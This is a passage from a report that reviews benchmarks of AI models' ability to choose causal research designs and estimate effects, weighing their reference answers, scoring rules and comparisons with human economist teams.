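| Adjustment for observed variables | 30 of 39 (77%) | 11 of 39 (28%) | 14.3% |
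| Randomised trial | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2.1% |
| All | 146 of 173 (84%) | 52 of 173 (30%) | 15.8% |

Regression discontinuity was the easiest to recognise, probably because a score and a cutoff stand out in a data file. Adjustment was the hardest, since nothing in the columns indicates it. The overall pass rate rose from 30.1% to 37.9%, but this is only a rough measure of progress between the two models because Sawarni and colleagues revised the benchmark in between.

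### How much of the failure comes from the reference answers

GPT-5.3 failed on 108 designs, and two repeated disagreements with the reference account for 52 of them.

In 28 regression discontinuity answers, the model gave the estimand as LATE where the reference had CATE, the conditional average treatment effect. The CATE is the average effect among people who share some characteristic, in this case a score at the cutoff:

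CATE at c = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

LATE at c = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | compliers, X = c]

If the cutoff alone decides who gets the treatment, everybody at the cutoff is a complier, and the two lines describe the same number. Economists also often call such an effect "local" simply because it applies near the cutoff. One paper in the benchmark, Hall's 2015 study of what happens when extremists win primaries, compares extremists' narrow wins with their narrow losses. A political scientist could call its result a local average treatment effect, and few colleagues would object. Under the benchmark's rule, though, the 28 labels meant that at most 16 of the 44 regression discontinuity designs could pass.

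The other 24 answers concern the Infant Health and Development Program, the home-visit study that GPT-5.3 treated as a randomised trial. The reference design instead adjusts for 25 background variables. The original study was a randomised trial in which researchers at eight sites offered home visits, parent groups and a place at a child development centre to 377 families with premature, low-birth-weight babies, and compared them with 608 control families.

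Statisticians now use a version of the trial's data that Jennifer Hill altered in 2011 to test estimation methods. She removed every treated child whose mother was not white (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021, *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*). That left 139 treated children and 608 controls, and the two groups were no longer comparable. She also replaced the children's real outcomes with simulated ones so that the true effect would be known. Hill's file has 25 background variables, the same number as the reference design, so the benchmark's data very probably come from it. A simulation can produce any number of such files, which would explain how one programme supplied at least 24 of the benchmark's 40 questions on adjustment.

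Adjusting for all 25 variables removes the bias in Hill's data because the simulated outcomes are generated from those variables, as *Finding Valid Adjustments under Non-ignorability with Minimal DAG Knowledge* (2021) points out. The list of variables in *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effect with Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings and U-Statistic Regression* (2021) does not include the mother's ethnicity, which determined who stayed in the treated group. An economist would worry about that omission with real test scores, but it does no harm in the simulation.

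GPT-5.3 was therefore right that the programme was a randomised trial, but wrong to treat the data in the file as randomised. It could have noticed the problem with one line of code, because random assignment rarely produces groups of 139 and 608 people with different backgrounds. Still, the mistake was reasonable if the model recognised the famous trial.

Sawarni and colleagues do not recalculate their pass rate without these disagreements, but their counts make it possible to put limits on it:

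| Answers accepted | Designs that pass |
|---|---|
| Only those that match the reference | 66 of 174 (37.9%) |
| Also the 28 regression discontinuity answers with LATE | at most 94 of 174 (54.0%) |
| Also the 24 answers that saw a randomised trial | at most 118 of 174 (67.8%) |

If both groups are forgiven, between 69 and 118 of the 174 answers pass. The exact number is uncertain because some of the 52 answers in those groups also contain other errors. About 45% of the 108 failures, or 49 answers, had more than one error, so at least three of the 52 had only one and would join the 66 that already pass. All 24 trial answers are among those 49 because they left the controls empty, but that omission follows from their first mistake, since a randomised trial needs no controls.

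Accepting the LATE label seems clearly fair. The trial answers are more debatable because the data contained a warning, but counting one misreading of one programme 24 times makes little sense. Excluding those questions gives 66 of 150, or 44.0%, before any allowance for the LATE label.

The strategy score changes even more. GPT-5.3 named the wrong strategy on 33 questions, and 24 of those were the trial answers. Counting them as right would raise its score to 94.8%. Some questions' wording still contains hints, so the higher score wouldn't prove that the model can choose designs well, but the benchmark is poor evidence that it lacked that skill.

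### CauSciBench

*CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, gives a model a question and tests whether it can choose a method and variables, write the code and interpret the output. Its more than 300 questions come from published research, textbook examples and synthetic scenarios. The benchmark scores the method, variables and estimate separately. It counts an estimate as accurate only if it is within 5% of the reference, which is usually much stricter than requiring it to fall inside a confidence interval.

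A sample question, "What is the effect of education on earnings?", comes from a 1993 study by the economist David Card. The question contains no clue to the study's design, but one column in the data records whether the person's county has a four-year college. Card used this as an instrument, reasoning that a nearby college makes it easier to stay in education. The reference estimate is 0.132 on the logarithm of wages, or roughly 14% more pay for each extra year of schooling.

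For the questions from published research, Acharya and colleagues report these scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Method (F1) | Treatment right | Outcome right | Controls right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.9 | 83.9% | 92.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7% | 95.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0% | 94.7% | 51.9% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's named methods that are correct with the share of correct methods that the model names. All four models usually identified which column was the cause and which was the effect. They did worse on the method and the controls, and the newer models improved much more on the method than on the controls.

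The typical mistake was to default to ordinary least squares, the standard regression of an outcome on a treatment and some controls. In Card's data, this would compare the wages of people with more and less schooling, so the estimated effect of schooling would include any effect of ambition or family money that the controls missed. Smaller models made this mistake more often.

GPT-5 mini did much worse on real studies, averaging 54.0, than on textbook examples (82.0) or synthetic ones (81.8). It could not have seen the synthetic data before, which suggests that memorisation does not explain its equally high scores on the textbook examples. Acharya and colleagues attribute the lower scores on real studies to messier data, more variables and more complex designs.

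The prompt also affected scores. On the real studies, GPT-5 mini scored 60.6 with a plain instruction and between 49.6 and 53.8 with three more elaborate prompts that told it to reason step by step, write a program or alternate between reasoning and action. The 11-point gap between the best and worst prompts is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. With two of the elaborate prompts, o3 finished its code less than half the time.

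The abstract of *CauSciBench*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the choice of method the key bottleneck for the seven "frontier" models it covers. The four in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have replaced them all. A later system, *Causal AI Scientist*, ran on the same benchmark. It picks a method with a decision tree, checks the method's assumptions against the data and changes method if they fail. It had the best average across model families, but these included the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the result is better evidence of the value of the checks than of what current models can do.

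### InterveneBench

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) contains 744 peer-reviewed studies of policies such as tax reforms and health insurance. The model reads the policy's name, region, dates and aim, plus a description of the dataset but not the data itself, and proposes a study. This is closer to a researcher's position when choosing a design, except that the model must pick one of five methods listed in the prompt. Three are difference-in-differences, instrumental variables and regression discontinuity. The others are propensity score matching, which pairs treated and untreated units that were about equally likely to get the treatment, and synthetic control, which builds a comparison for a treated place from a weighted mix of untreated ones.

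AI agents extracted the reference designs from the papers, and four experts with graduate training in economics and public policy reviewed them. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then marked each answer out of 45:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Method | 10 |
| Treatment variable | 10 |
| Treated and control groups | 10 |
| Control variables | 5 |
| Outcome variable | 5 |
| Reasons for the method | 2 |
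| Predicted direction of the effect, and why | 3 |

This rule is much more lenient than CausalReasoningBenchmark's. An answer with the wrong method can still get 33 of the 45 points, or 0.73 on Shi and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale. The last three points are for correctly guessing the policy's effect, which has little to do with design. An answer gets full marks for controls if it includes more than half of the published list, and it loses nothing for adding a variable that biases the estimate.

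Shi and colleagues used the 74 papers published in 2025 as their main test, since the models were less likely to have read them. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, had the highest score of the models working alone, 0.578, and chose the published method 49.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it most often, 54.1% of the time. Both rates are lower than the 56.8% a program would get by always choosing difference-in-differences, the method used in 42 of the 74 papers.

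On the 670 older papers, GPT-5.1 scored 0.746, and Shi and colleagues think it had memorized them. Memory may well have helped, but it should have helped most with the method, which is the easiest part of a study to remember. The model's success rate at choosing the method was only slightly higher than on the 2025 papers (52.9% against 49.3%), and most of the improvement was in the variables and groups. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of memory, because the two sets contain different mixes of methods and some of the 2025 papers had probably circulated as drafts for years.

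The most common error was to confuse difference-in-differences with instrumental variables. Both can look suitable when a policy spreads gradually and the places that adopt it early differ from the rest. Models also rarely proposed matching. Some chose the same method as the published study but gave a plausible but incorrect account of how the policy worked.

Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a system of seven AI agents that share the work. It raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665, but success at choosing the method rose only to 51.5%, and much of the gain came from the outcome and control variables. One agent invents a dataset, and another checks whether the design's assumptions hold in it. Parallel trends in invented data are not evidence about a real policy, and they report three cases in which the invented data supported the wrong method.

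The reported figures for the choice of method are not entirely consistent. The main results give STRIDES with GPT-5.1 an accuracy of 51.5%, but a separate breakdown of errors shows it choosing correctly for 52 of the 74 papers, or 70.3%. GPT-5.1 alone also scores higher for its reasons (0.530) than for its methods (0.493), even though points for reasons are available only if the method is right. The breakdown for the models working alone is closer to the main results. It puts both GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 at about 51%, below the 56.8% from always answering difference-in-differences.

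### When the published design is not the only good one

All three benchmarks measure agreement with a published study, but the claim being tested is about credibility. A model can propose a good design that differs from the published one, or match a published design that is weak.

CausalReasoningBenchmark's voting question illustrates the first problem. It comes from "Is Voting Habit Forming? New Evidence from Experiments and Regression Discontinuities", a paper by the political scientists Alexander Coppock and Donald Green that uses two designs to answer one research question. One design uses the mailing, and the other compares people who were just old enough to vote in an election with people who were slightly too young. A model that proposed the age cutoff would fail the version of the benchmark question that has the mailing as its reference. The only wording in that question that rules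 out the age cutoff also gives the mailing away.

Card's instrument is an example of the second problem. People who live near a college may also live near better schools or better-paid jobs, so the college's location could be related to their earnings for reasons other than their education. A model that repeated the instrument from a textbook would get the mark for the method, but a model that rejected it for this reason would not.

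Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference is a limitation and suggest accepting several. Experts could list every design they would accept before seeing any answers, each with its own estimand and reference number. If a model proposes a sensible design that nobody listed, someone has to rule on it afterwards, and such rulings can change the score a lot, as they did in CausalVerify. Human teams also make different defensible choices with the same data, so the lists could get long.

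A second answer to the objection is to use only studies that other researchers have reanalysed. Sawarni and colleagues did this for their political science questions, using three reanalyses that include "How much should we trust instrumental variable estimates in political science?" A reanalysis can catch coding errors and instruments that barely affect the treatment, but it can't show that an instrument satisfies the exclusion restriction. Sawarni and colleagues also selected clear and defensible cases, which makes the answer key more reliable but leaves out the unclear ones, where choosing a design takes the most judgement.

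The most promising alternative is to mark the assumptions instead of the label. A judge would check whether the answer states what must be true for the design to work, how that could fail in this setting, and what evidence would reveal the failure. Two models could then both do well with different designs. In the training example, a model would get few marks for writing that parallel trends must hold, which is true of every difference-in-differences study, and many for asking whether the region set up its course because a factory had closed. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) addresses assumptions of this kind in one policy area. Shi and colleagues include critical assumptions in their formal definition of a research design, but their rubric gives no points for them. The drawback of marking assumptions is that the judge has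 to know the setting well enough to tell a real threat from an invented one.

In 17 of its 173 answers, GPT-5 included a variable that the benchmark lists as harmful, such as one that the treatment itself changes. This is an error whichever design the judge prefers, so the count is more useful than the total of 121 designs that failed. Giving economists the same test would also help. If many of them wrote LATE (local average treatment effect) for a regression discontinuity, the low pass rate would be due more to the marking than to the model.

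In simulated worlds, the test builder knows what causes what and doesn't need a published design. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu and Peng (2026) had AI agents run their own experiments to find the causes of an outcome. Of the errors they could attribute, 94.4% came from the design of the experiments when the relationships were linear, and 84.5% when they were not. This suggests that weakness in design is not just a product of disputed answer keys. But deciding which experiment to run is a different skill from finding a natural experiment. Design was also hard to separate from analysis. In 80% of the linear runs with stored observational data, the agents had already collected enough data to identify the causes but failed to build an estimator that would do it.

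## Scoring AI where the true effect is known

A test builder who knows the true effect needs no reference design, and there are two ways to know it. One is to generate the data from equations, with an effect the builder chooses. The other is to take a question that researchers have already answered with a randomised trial, hide the trial's control group, and see whether an AI analyst gets the same answer from observational data, meaning records of people who were not randomly assigned to treatment.

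The training course example shows how equations work. Suppose a computer program simulates jobseekers, half of them energetic. Energetic people take the course 80% of the time and the others 20%. Being energetic raises the chance of a job by 10 percentage points, and the course raises it by 3. Trained people are then 9 points more likely to have a job than untrained people: 3 points from the course and 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 from energy. An analyst can recover the 3 by comparing trained and untrained people who are equally energetic, but only if the data record who is energetic. Otherwise, the right response is to say that the course's effect can't be recovered from the data.

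### Choosing experiments in a simulated world

Causal Discovery Bench uses equations like these, with random strings as variable names. An agent gets a budget to spend on observing cases or on experiments that set chosen variables to chosen values. It must name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects.

Finding direct causes takes some care. If the training course worked only by giving people a certificate, an experiment that assigned the course at random would still raise employment, and an agent might wrongly report the course as a direct cause. To rule this out, it has to vary the course while holding the certificate fixed. Liu and Peng call this a controlled experiment. They attribute each wrong answer to the first of four levels at which the agent failed:

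1. Design an experiment that isolates the direct effect.
2. Test every candidate variable.
3. Give each test a large enough sample.
4. Resolve evidence that conflicts.

The first three levels count as experimental design. Across 6,727 runs with 13 models, they account for 94.4% of attributed errors in linear worlds and 84.5% in nonlinear ones.

These shares depend heavily on a scoring rule. The rule counts only experiments as evidence, so it treats a cause as untested even if the agent could have identified it from its observational data. Liu and Peng tested the effect of this rule by running the missing regressions themselves on the data that agents had bought. When they credited agents with the correct results, the share of the 3,643 linear errors attributed to design fell from 94.0% to 31.3%. In 65.0% of the errors, the agent now counted as having the evidence but drawing no answer from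 it, so much of the bad design in the headline figure could equally be classed as bad analysis. This recount is generous to the agents, which never ran those regressions. But it fits the earlier finding that they often failed to build an estimator from sufficient data, as they also did in 68% of the nonlinear runs with stored data.

One older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also made 2,876 of the 3,091 errors attributed to the four models with at least twenty each. It could usually identify the right causes when given data from controlled experiments, doing so in 14 of 15 worlds, compared with 9 of 15 when the data came from uncontrolled experiments. But it rarely ran controlled experiments itself. Even with a budget 125 times larger, only 15% of its runs included one. The larger budget did raise its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables.

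Instructions improved the models' behaviour more than their accuracy. Given a written five-step procedure, three models went from running no controlled experiments to running between 2.7 and 4.5 per run, but they found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of runs without the procedure. That result is less impressive given that a short script that ran regressions on observational data succeeded in 296 of 300 trials with a fifth of the standard budget.

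A benchmark in which agents repair a failing system is much harder for current models. In *ACED* by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), something has reduced the output of a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change, and by how much. The program then simulates the recommended fix and scores it:

score = (result with the agent's fix − result with no fix) / (result with the best fix − result with no fix)

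A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement the best fix would. If the best fix would raise a greenhouse's yield by 20 kilograms, for example, the agent's fix must raise it by at least 18. The agent must also explain what went wrong.

GPT-6 Astra passed both parts in 43% of 54 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model in the test stayed below 4%. The two GPT models tested the right controls in the right direction in almost 90% of runs, but only about half of their runs tried a fix that worked. The other runs usually missed a second control or the right dose. No model fixed more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes.

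Some of the difficulty lies in search and memory more than causal reasoning. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix in about 51% of worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

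A companion set of tasks specifies the causal question or decision and leaves the agent to collect the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the set's main questions, even though it almost never repaired a system. Deciding what to test therefore seems to be a separate skill from answering a well-posed question. But the companion scores also depend on the software around the model, as GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with one agent design and 77% with another.

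### Scoring the decision not to answer

Tests based on published studies can hardly measure whether an AI analyst recognizes when it cannot answer a question, because researchers seldom publish studies that failed to answer theirs. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) found that 99.6% of the cases in their benchmark's real-world sources were answerable, so they had to create unanswerable ones.

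Each CausalDS task has a short story and a question. The hidden equations determine whether perfect measurements of the observable variables would be enough to recover the requested effect. If not, the correct answer is to abstain. Twelve models took an exam of 100 tasks in realistic proportions and a harder exam of 200 tasks, three times each. About half of the tasks in the first exam and most in the harder one also require data analysis.

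An analyst can fail by answering an unanswerable question or by refusing an answerable one. A single accuracy figure can hide either failure. If 10 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a model that never abstains could still score 90%. On the hard exam, the results for seven of the models were:

| Model | Abstained correctly | Answered when it should have abstained | Abstained when it should have answered |
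|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.1% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 67.2% | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3% | 48.3% | 3.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 35.2% | 44.6% | 20.2% |

On the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra was right on 95.8% of the tasks where abstaining was correct or the model abstained. The next best model, GPT-5.5, was right on 72.5%, but the exam had only about 16 unanswerable tasks.

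Instrumental variables caused much of the overclaiming. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but it is unmeasured. Using the subsidy as an instrument gives the effect of irrigation only among farmers whom the subsidy persuades to irrigate (the local average treatment effect). The task concerns the effect across all farmers (the average treatment effect), so Leban and colleagues count it as unanswerable. On hard-exam tasks with this structure, the models' success rates ranged from 30.3% to 100%. On the other structure that is unanswerable by construction, ten of the twelve models were right more than 92% of the time.

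The abstention score therefore largely measures whether a model distinguishes the LATE from the ATE. Marking a LATE estimate wrong is fair when the task names the ATE, but an economist would rarely answer only "unanswerable". They would report the estimate for the persuaded farmers and say that it might not apply to the rest, which is more useful to a ministry than a refusal. A better scoring rule would give credit for that answer.

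The models also refused to answer some questions that could be answered. An effect can be estimated despite an unmeasured confounder if the treatment works only through a measured step that the confounder doesn't influence directly. If the training course helped only through its certificate, and energy affected who took the course but not which trainees got the certificate, an analyst could estimate the effect of the course on certificates and the effect of certificates on employment, then combine them. The models' average pass rate on hard-exam tasks of this kind was only 40.8%, largely because they refused to answer. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of these tasks and Gemma 4 26B passed 4.2%.

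Even when models were right to give an answer, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. Although GPT-6 Astra made the best yes-or-no decisions, its weak intervals put it fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

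### What simulated worlds leave out

The stories in CausalDS describe what causes what. The irrigation story explicitly identifies permeability as an unobserved factor that affects erosion. Every model tested could reconstruct such causal links almost perfectly. A researcher studying a real subsidy would have to suspect that soil mattered, perhaps after talking to an agronomist, and then find out whether anyone had measured it.

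Other benchmarks deliberately make background knowledge useless. Causal Discovery Bench does this by giving variables random names. ACED uses realistic names, but the program assigns each control's causal role at random, so knowing about greenhouses gives an agent no advantage.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a good reason for this in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, using an invented drink. They gave models data in which the drink was either good or bad for health, and named it "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, so it was right only half the time.

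All three models are obsolete, as are the ten in the main benchmark, CausalPitfalls, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. It has 15 types of statistical trap, each with five simulated datasets and five versions of a question. The best model, o4-mini, scored 43.0% on average when it could write code. Test builders can still learn from how the questions vary. The easiest version of a question might name the confounder and include an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Between the easiest and hardest versions, o4-mini's score fell from 56.7% to 32.8% with code and from 60.7% to 17.8% without it. A test with only the easiest versions would have greatly overstated what the model could do without such hints.

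Failures in simulated worlds are hard to explain away, because the true effect is known and an agent that forgets to hold other variables fixed would make the same mistake in a real laboratory. Successes are weaker evidence about research design, because identification strategies in economics and political science usually come from facts about laws, institutions and history. A researcher might know that a ministry ran out of money halfway through an alphabetical list, or that a court delayed a reform in some districts. A simulation contains such an accident only if the builder programmed it, and the builder then has to mention it somewhere. Agents in Causal Discovery Bench and ACED can also run their own experiments, so they never need to find a natural experiment.

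### LaLonde's comparison

A randomised trial can provide a benchmark in a real setting. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde used one to test the methods that economists then relied on to evaluate training programmes. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes his study and how later researchers interpreted it.

The National Supported Work programme gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former offenders and people who had been addicted to drugs. It assigned places by lottery. By comparing lottery winners with losers, LaLonde estimated that training raised earnings in 1978 by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

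He then replaced the people who had lost the lottery with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). This put him in the position of a researcher who has data on trainees but no trial. Seven standard regression methods gave widely scattered answers, many of them large and negative, as if training had cost people thousands of dollars. The standard errors were modest, and tests of model fit were little help in choosing the right model.

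The surveyed men were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the training, men in the trial earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 in the CPS sample and $19,000 in the PSID sample.

In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 trainees and raised the trial's estimate to $1,794. They then used propensity scores to compare trainees with similar surveyed men, and got estimates close to the trial's.

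Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with modern methods and found that this success was fragile. For Dehejia and Wahba's men, the results were:

| Comparison group | Trial estimate | Estimates without the trial's controls |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, no adjustment | $1,794 | −$8,497 |
| CPS, adjusted | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the trial |
| PSID, no adjustment | $1,794 | −$15,204 |
| PSID, adjusted | $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
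| PSID, adjusted, only men with good matches | $306 | All negative |

On LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates were negative too. Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, estimating the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began, when the true effect had to be zero. The trial data correctly gave a figure near zero, but every method that used the surveys gave a large negative one. The trainees and the surveyed men evidently still differed in ways the adjustment missed. The close match between the CPS estimates and the trial may therefore owe a good deal to luck.

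An AI analyst could be lucky in the same way, so the test should also score whether the analyst ran a placebo test and what it concluded. An analyst that reported the 1975 problem and declined to give an estimate would deserve more credit than one that returned $1,800 without checking.

Errors would be easier to compare in dollars, alongside the trial's own margin of error, than as a percentage of the trial's estimate. Two earlier reanalyses used percentages, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025). By that measure, a $500 miss is a 28% error if the trial's estimate is $1,794 but a 163% error if it is $306.

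### An AI analyst on LaLonde's data

Only one published study appears to have tested an AI analyst on LaLonde's comparison. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) tested oci-agent, a tool they built at Netflix. In this tool, a language model runs a prepared statistical notebook and a second AI role, the critic, reviews the results.

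LaLonde's data are so famous that a model might have memorized the answer of $1,794. Chou and colleagues therefore resampled the data, renamed the columns and changed the true effect by adding amounts to the trainees' earnings. The model's estimate moved by about $800 on average for each $1,000 change in the true effect, whereas memorized answers would have stayed near $1,794.

They then compared the full tool with less structured uses of a language model on 20 resampled datasets. The full tool's median error was 19% (about $340) with the CPS comparison group and 52% (about $930) with the PSID group. A model that wrote its own code could not reliably keep its error below 100%, the error from answering zero every time. Telling it to use a suitable modern method did not solve the problem.

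The critic did not certify the PSID results in all but one replication, because the trainees and the surveyed people had too little in common. This was the right decision, given how badly the PSID comparison has performed for human researchers. But the critic was following checks written by people, and a check for similar measured characteristics cannot detect the unmeasured differences that a placebo test might reveal.

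This is a useful test of estimation, but it barely tests the choice of research design. The analysis plan was fixed in advance, so the model did not have to decide which people to compare or whether adjusting for their measured characteristics could work at all. One programme is also a very small sample, which is a particular concern here because modern methods perform unusually well on the CPS data.

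No published study appears to have given an AI analyst only the question behind a trial and let it find its own data and natural experiment. Such a test could use many less famous trials, or trials whose results are not yet published. The observational data would have to cover the same kind of people over the same period, because a 1976 trial of former offenders is a poor check on an estimate for all jobseekers. The test would also be limited to questions that have been studied with a randomised trial. Many of the questions that economists and political scientists care about, such as the effects of having a central bank, will never have one.

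## Comparing AI analysts with many human teams

When no trial exists and nobody agrees on the best design, a test builder can compare an AI analyst with a large number of competent researchers. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give dozens of teams the same question and data, have them work separately, and collect their estimates without treating any one as the right answer. The test builder then runs the AI on the same task many times and checks whether its estimates fall where the human ones do. This is fairer than marking the AI against one published design, because if it makes an unusual but sensible choice, some of the human teams will probably have made it too.

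### Interquartile range and nonstandard error

Suppose nine teams study the training course and report these effects on employment, in percentage points:

−1, 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 15

The median is 3. The value a quarter of the way up the list is 2 and the value three quarters of the way up is 4, so the interquartile range (IQR) is 4 − 2 = 2 points. The IQR measures only how far the middle half of the teams disagree. It would still be 2 if the last team had reported 150 instead of 15, so a comparison of AI with people also has to include the tails.

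The finance researcher Albert Menkveld and his colleagues call this kind of spread a nonstandard error. It describes how much an estimate would change with a different analyst, whereas a standard error describes how much it would change with a different sample. If each of the nine teams had a standard error of 1.5 points, sampling alone would produce an IQR of about 2 points (for a bell-shaped distribution, the IQR is 1.35 standard errors). The choice of analyst would then matter as much as the choice of sample, but a published table would normally show only the standard error.

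The term is meant to describe disagreement between defensible analyses, but researchers calculate the IQR from whatever the teams submit, so it also reflects disagreement caused by mistakes.

### How much human teams disagree

For *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues had 146 teams estimate how Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected the probability that the people it covered worked full-time. DACA is a 2012 US programme that gave some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children temporary permission to stay and work. The teams used 2006 to 2016 data from the American Community Survey, a large household survey, and could add the organisers' file of state policies. The organisers told them to work as though the study had been their own idea.

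Each team did the task three times. The first time, it chose its own design. The second time, the organisers specified the treated group and the comparison group and asked for what amounts to a difference-in-differences estimate. The third time, they also supplied cleaned data.

| Stage | What the organisers fixed | IQR of the effect | IQR of the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the data source | 3.1 points | 295,187 |
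| 2 | Also the design | 4.0 points | 29,144 |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 points | about 0 |

When Huntington-Klein and colleagues gave every team the same design, sample sizes became much more alike, but the estimates spread out slightly, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions. The spread fell below its original level only when the organisers cleaned the data, and even that reduction in variance was not statistically significant. A test builder therefore can't treat the first-stage spread as a measure of disagreement about design, because much of it came from decisions such as how to define a variable or whom to drop from the sample. The organisers also randomly assigned some teams to review each other's work between stages, and found no effect of peer review or researchers' experience on the reported effects.

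In Menkveld's own study, published in 2024, 164 teams used a record of 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large European companies, to test six hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that some feature of the market had not changed over time. The IQR of the teams' estimates ranged from 0.8 percentage points a year, for the share of client trades made with market orders, to 21.4 points, for clients' trading revenue. Some estimates were absurd, such as one team's figure of about minus six million percent a year for the change in a measure of clients' trading costs. Feedback helped these teams more than it had helped the economists in the DACA study, and the spread of their estimates fell by 47% over four stages.

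The futures hypotheses are about whether something changed, not what caused it. A team can therefore test them without an identification strategy, though it still has to decide what to measure and how to estimate a trend. The DACA task is closer to the kind of research design this report covers.

### AI on the DACA task

Serafin Grundl, a principal economist at the Federal Reserve, gave the three DACA tasks to three AI systems: OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.4, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6. *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* reports that the AI and human estimates generally had similar medians. It also reports that separate runs of the same model disagreed substantially, but the human estimates had wider tails.

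*When AI Beats Economists*, a second-hand account by RM Compare, a company that sells software for comparative marking, reports that repeated runs of one model sometimes gave effects with opposite signs. Once the task prescribed the design, the agents built very similar datasets and their estimates moved close together. The human teams' estimates had moved apart at that stage because some teams strayed from the prescribed design.

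The later stages work like the control runs described earlier. If the agents agree when they are given a design and disagree when they aren't, most of their disagreement at the first stage probably comes from choices that task left open, such as whom to compare with the people DACA covered. For the human teams, much of the disagreement came from carrying out the analysis. AI's narrower tails therefore partly reflect how well it follows instructions, which is useful but is weak evidence that it can choose a design.

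The similar medians are also slightly less impressive because the models may have learned what human teams typically did. Huntington-Klein and colleagues put their paper, data and code online well before these models came out.

In the second part of the study, AI judges ranked the submissions. Each judge read the code and write-ups of four submissions at a time, one from a human team and one from each AI system, and wrote a report comparing them. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) each did this for the same 300 groups of four. All three produced the same average ranking:

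1. Codex with GPT-5.4
2. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex
3. Claude Code with Opus 4.6
4. Human researchers

Opus 4.6 ranked both OpenAI models above itself, so a judge's preference for its own work does not explain the order among the AI systems. AI judges may still favour the way AI writes, with every robustness check listed and every choice justified. Human teams often leave such things out of their write-ups. These teams were also taking part in a study of how economists differ, and had no reason to expect a competition against AI. The ranking shows at least that human work does not stand out as better to a careful AI reader, though whether AI judges are reliable enough for this job is a separate problem.

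### GPT-5.2 on the futures task

The futures data allow a comparison of full distributions. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, ran GPT-5.2 on the task 158 times with the same project materials the human teams had received. The data were confidential, so the model saw only a description of them. The model wrote code, a program ran it locally, and the model revised the code if it crashed or left out a result.

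These are the estimates as reported, in percent a year:

| What might have changed | AI median | Human median | AI IQR | Human IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realised spread | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Clients' realised spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
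| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

The realised spread is roughly what a dealer earns from a trade, judged by where the price stands a little later.

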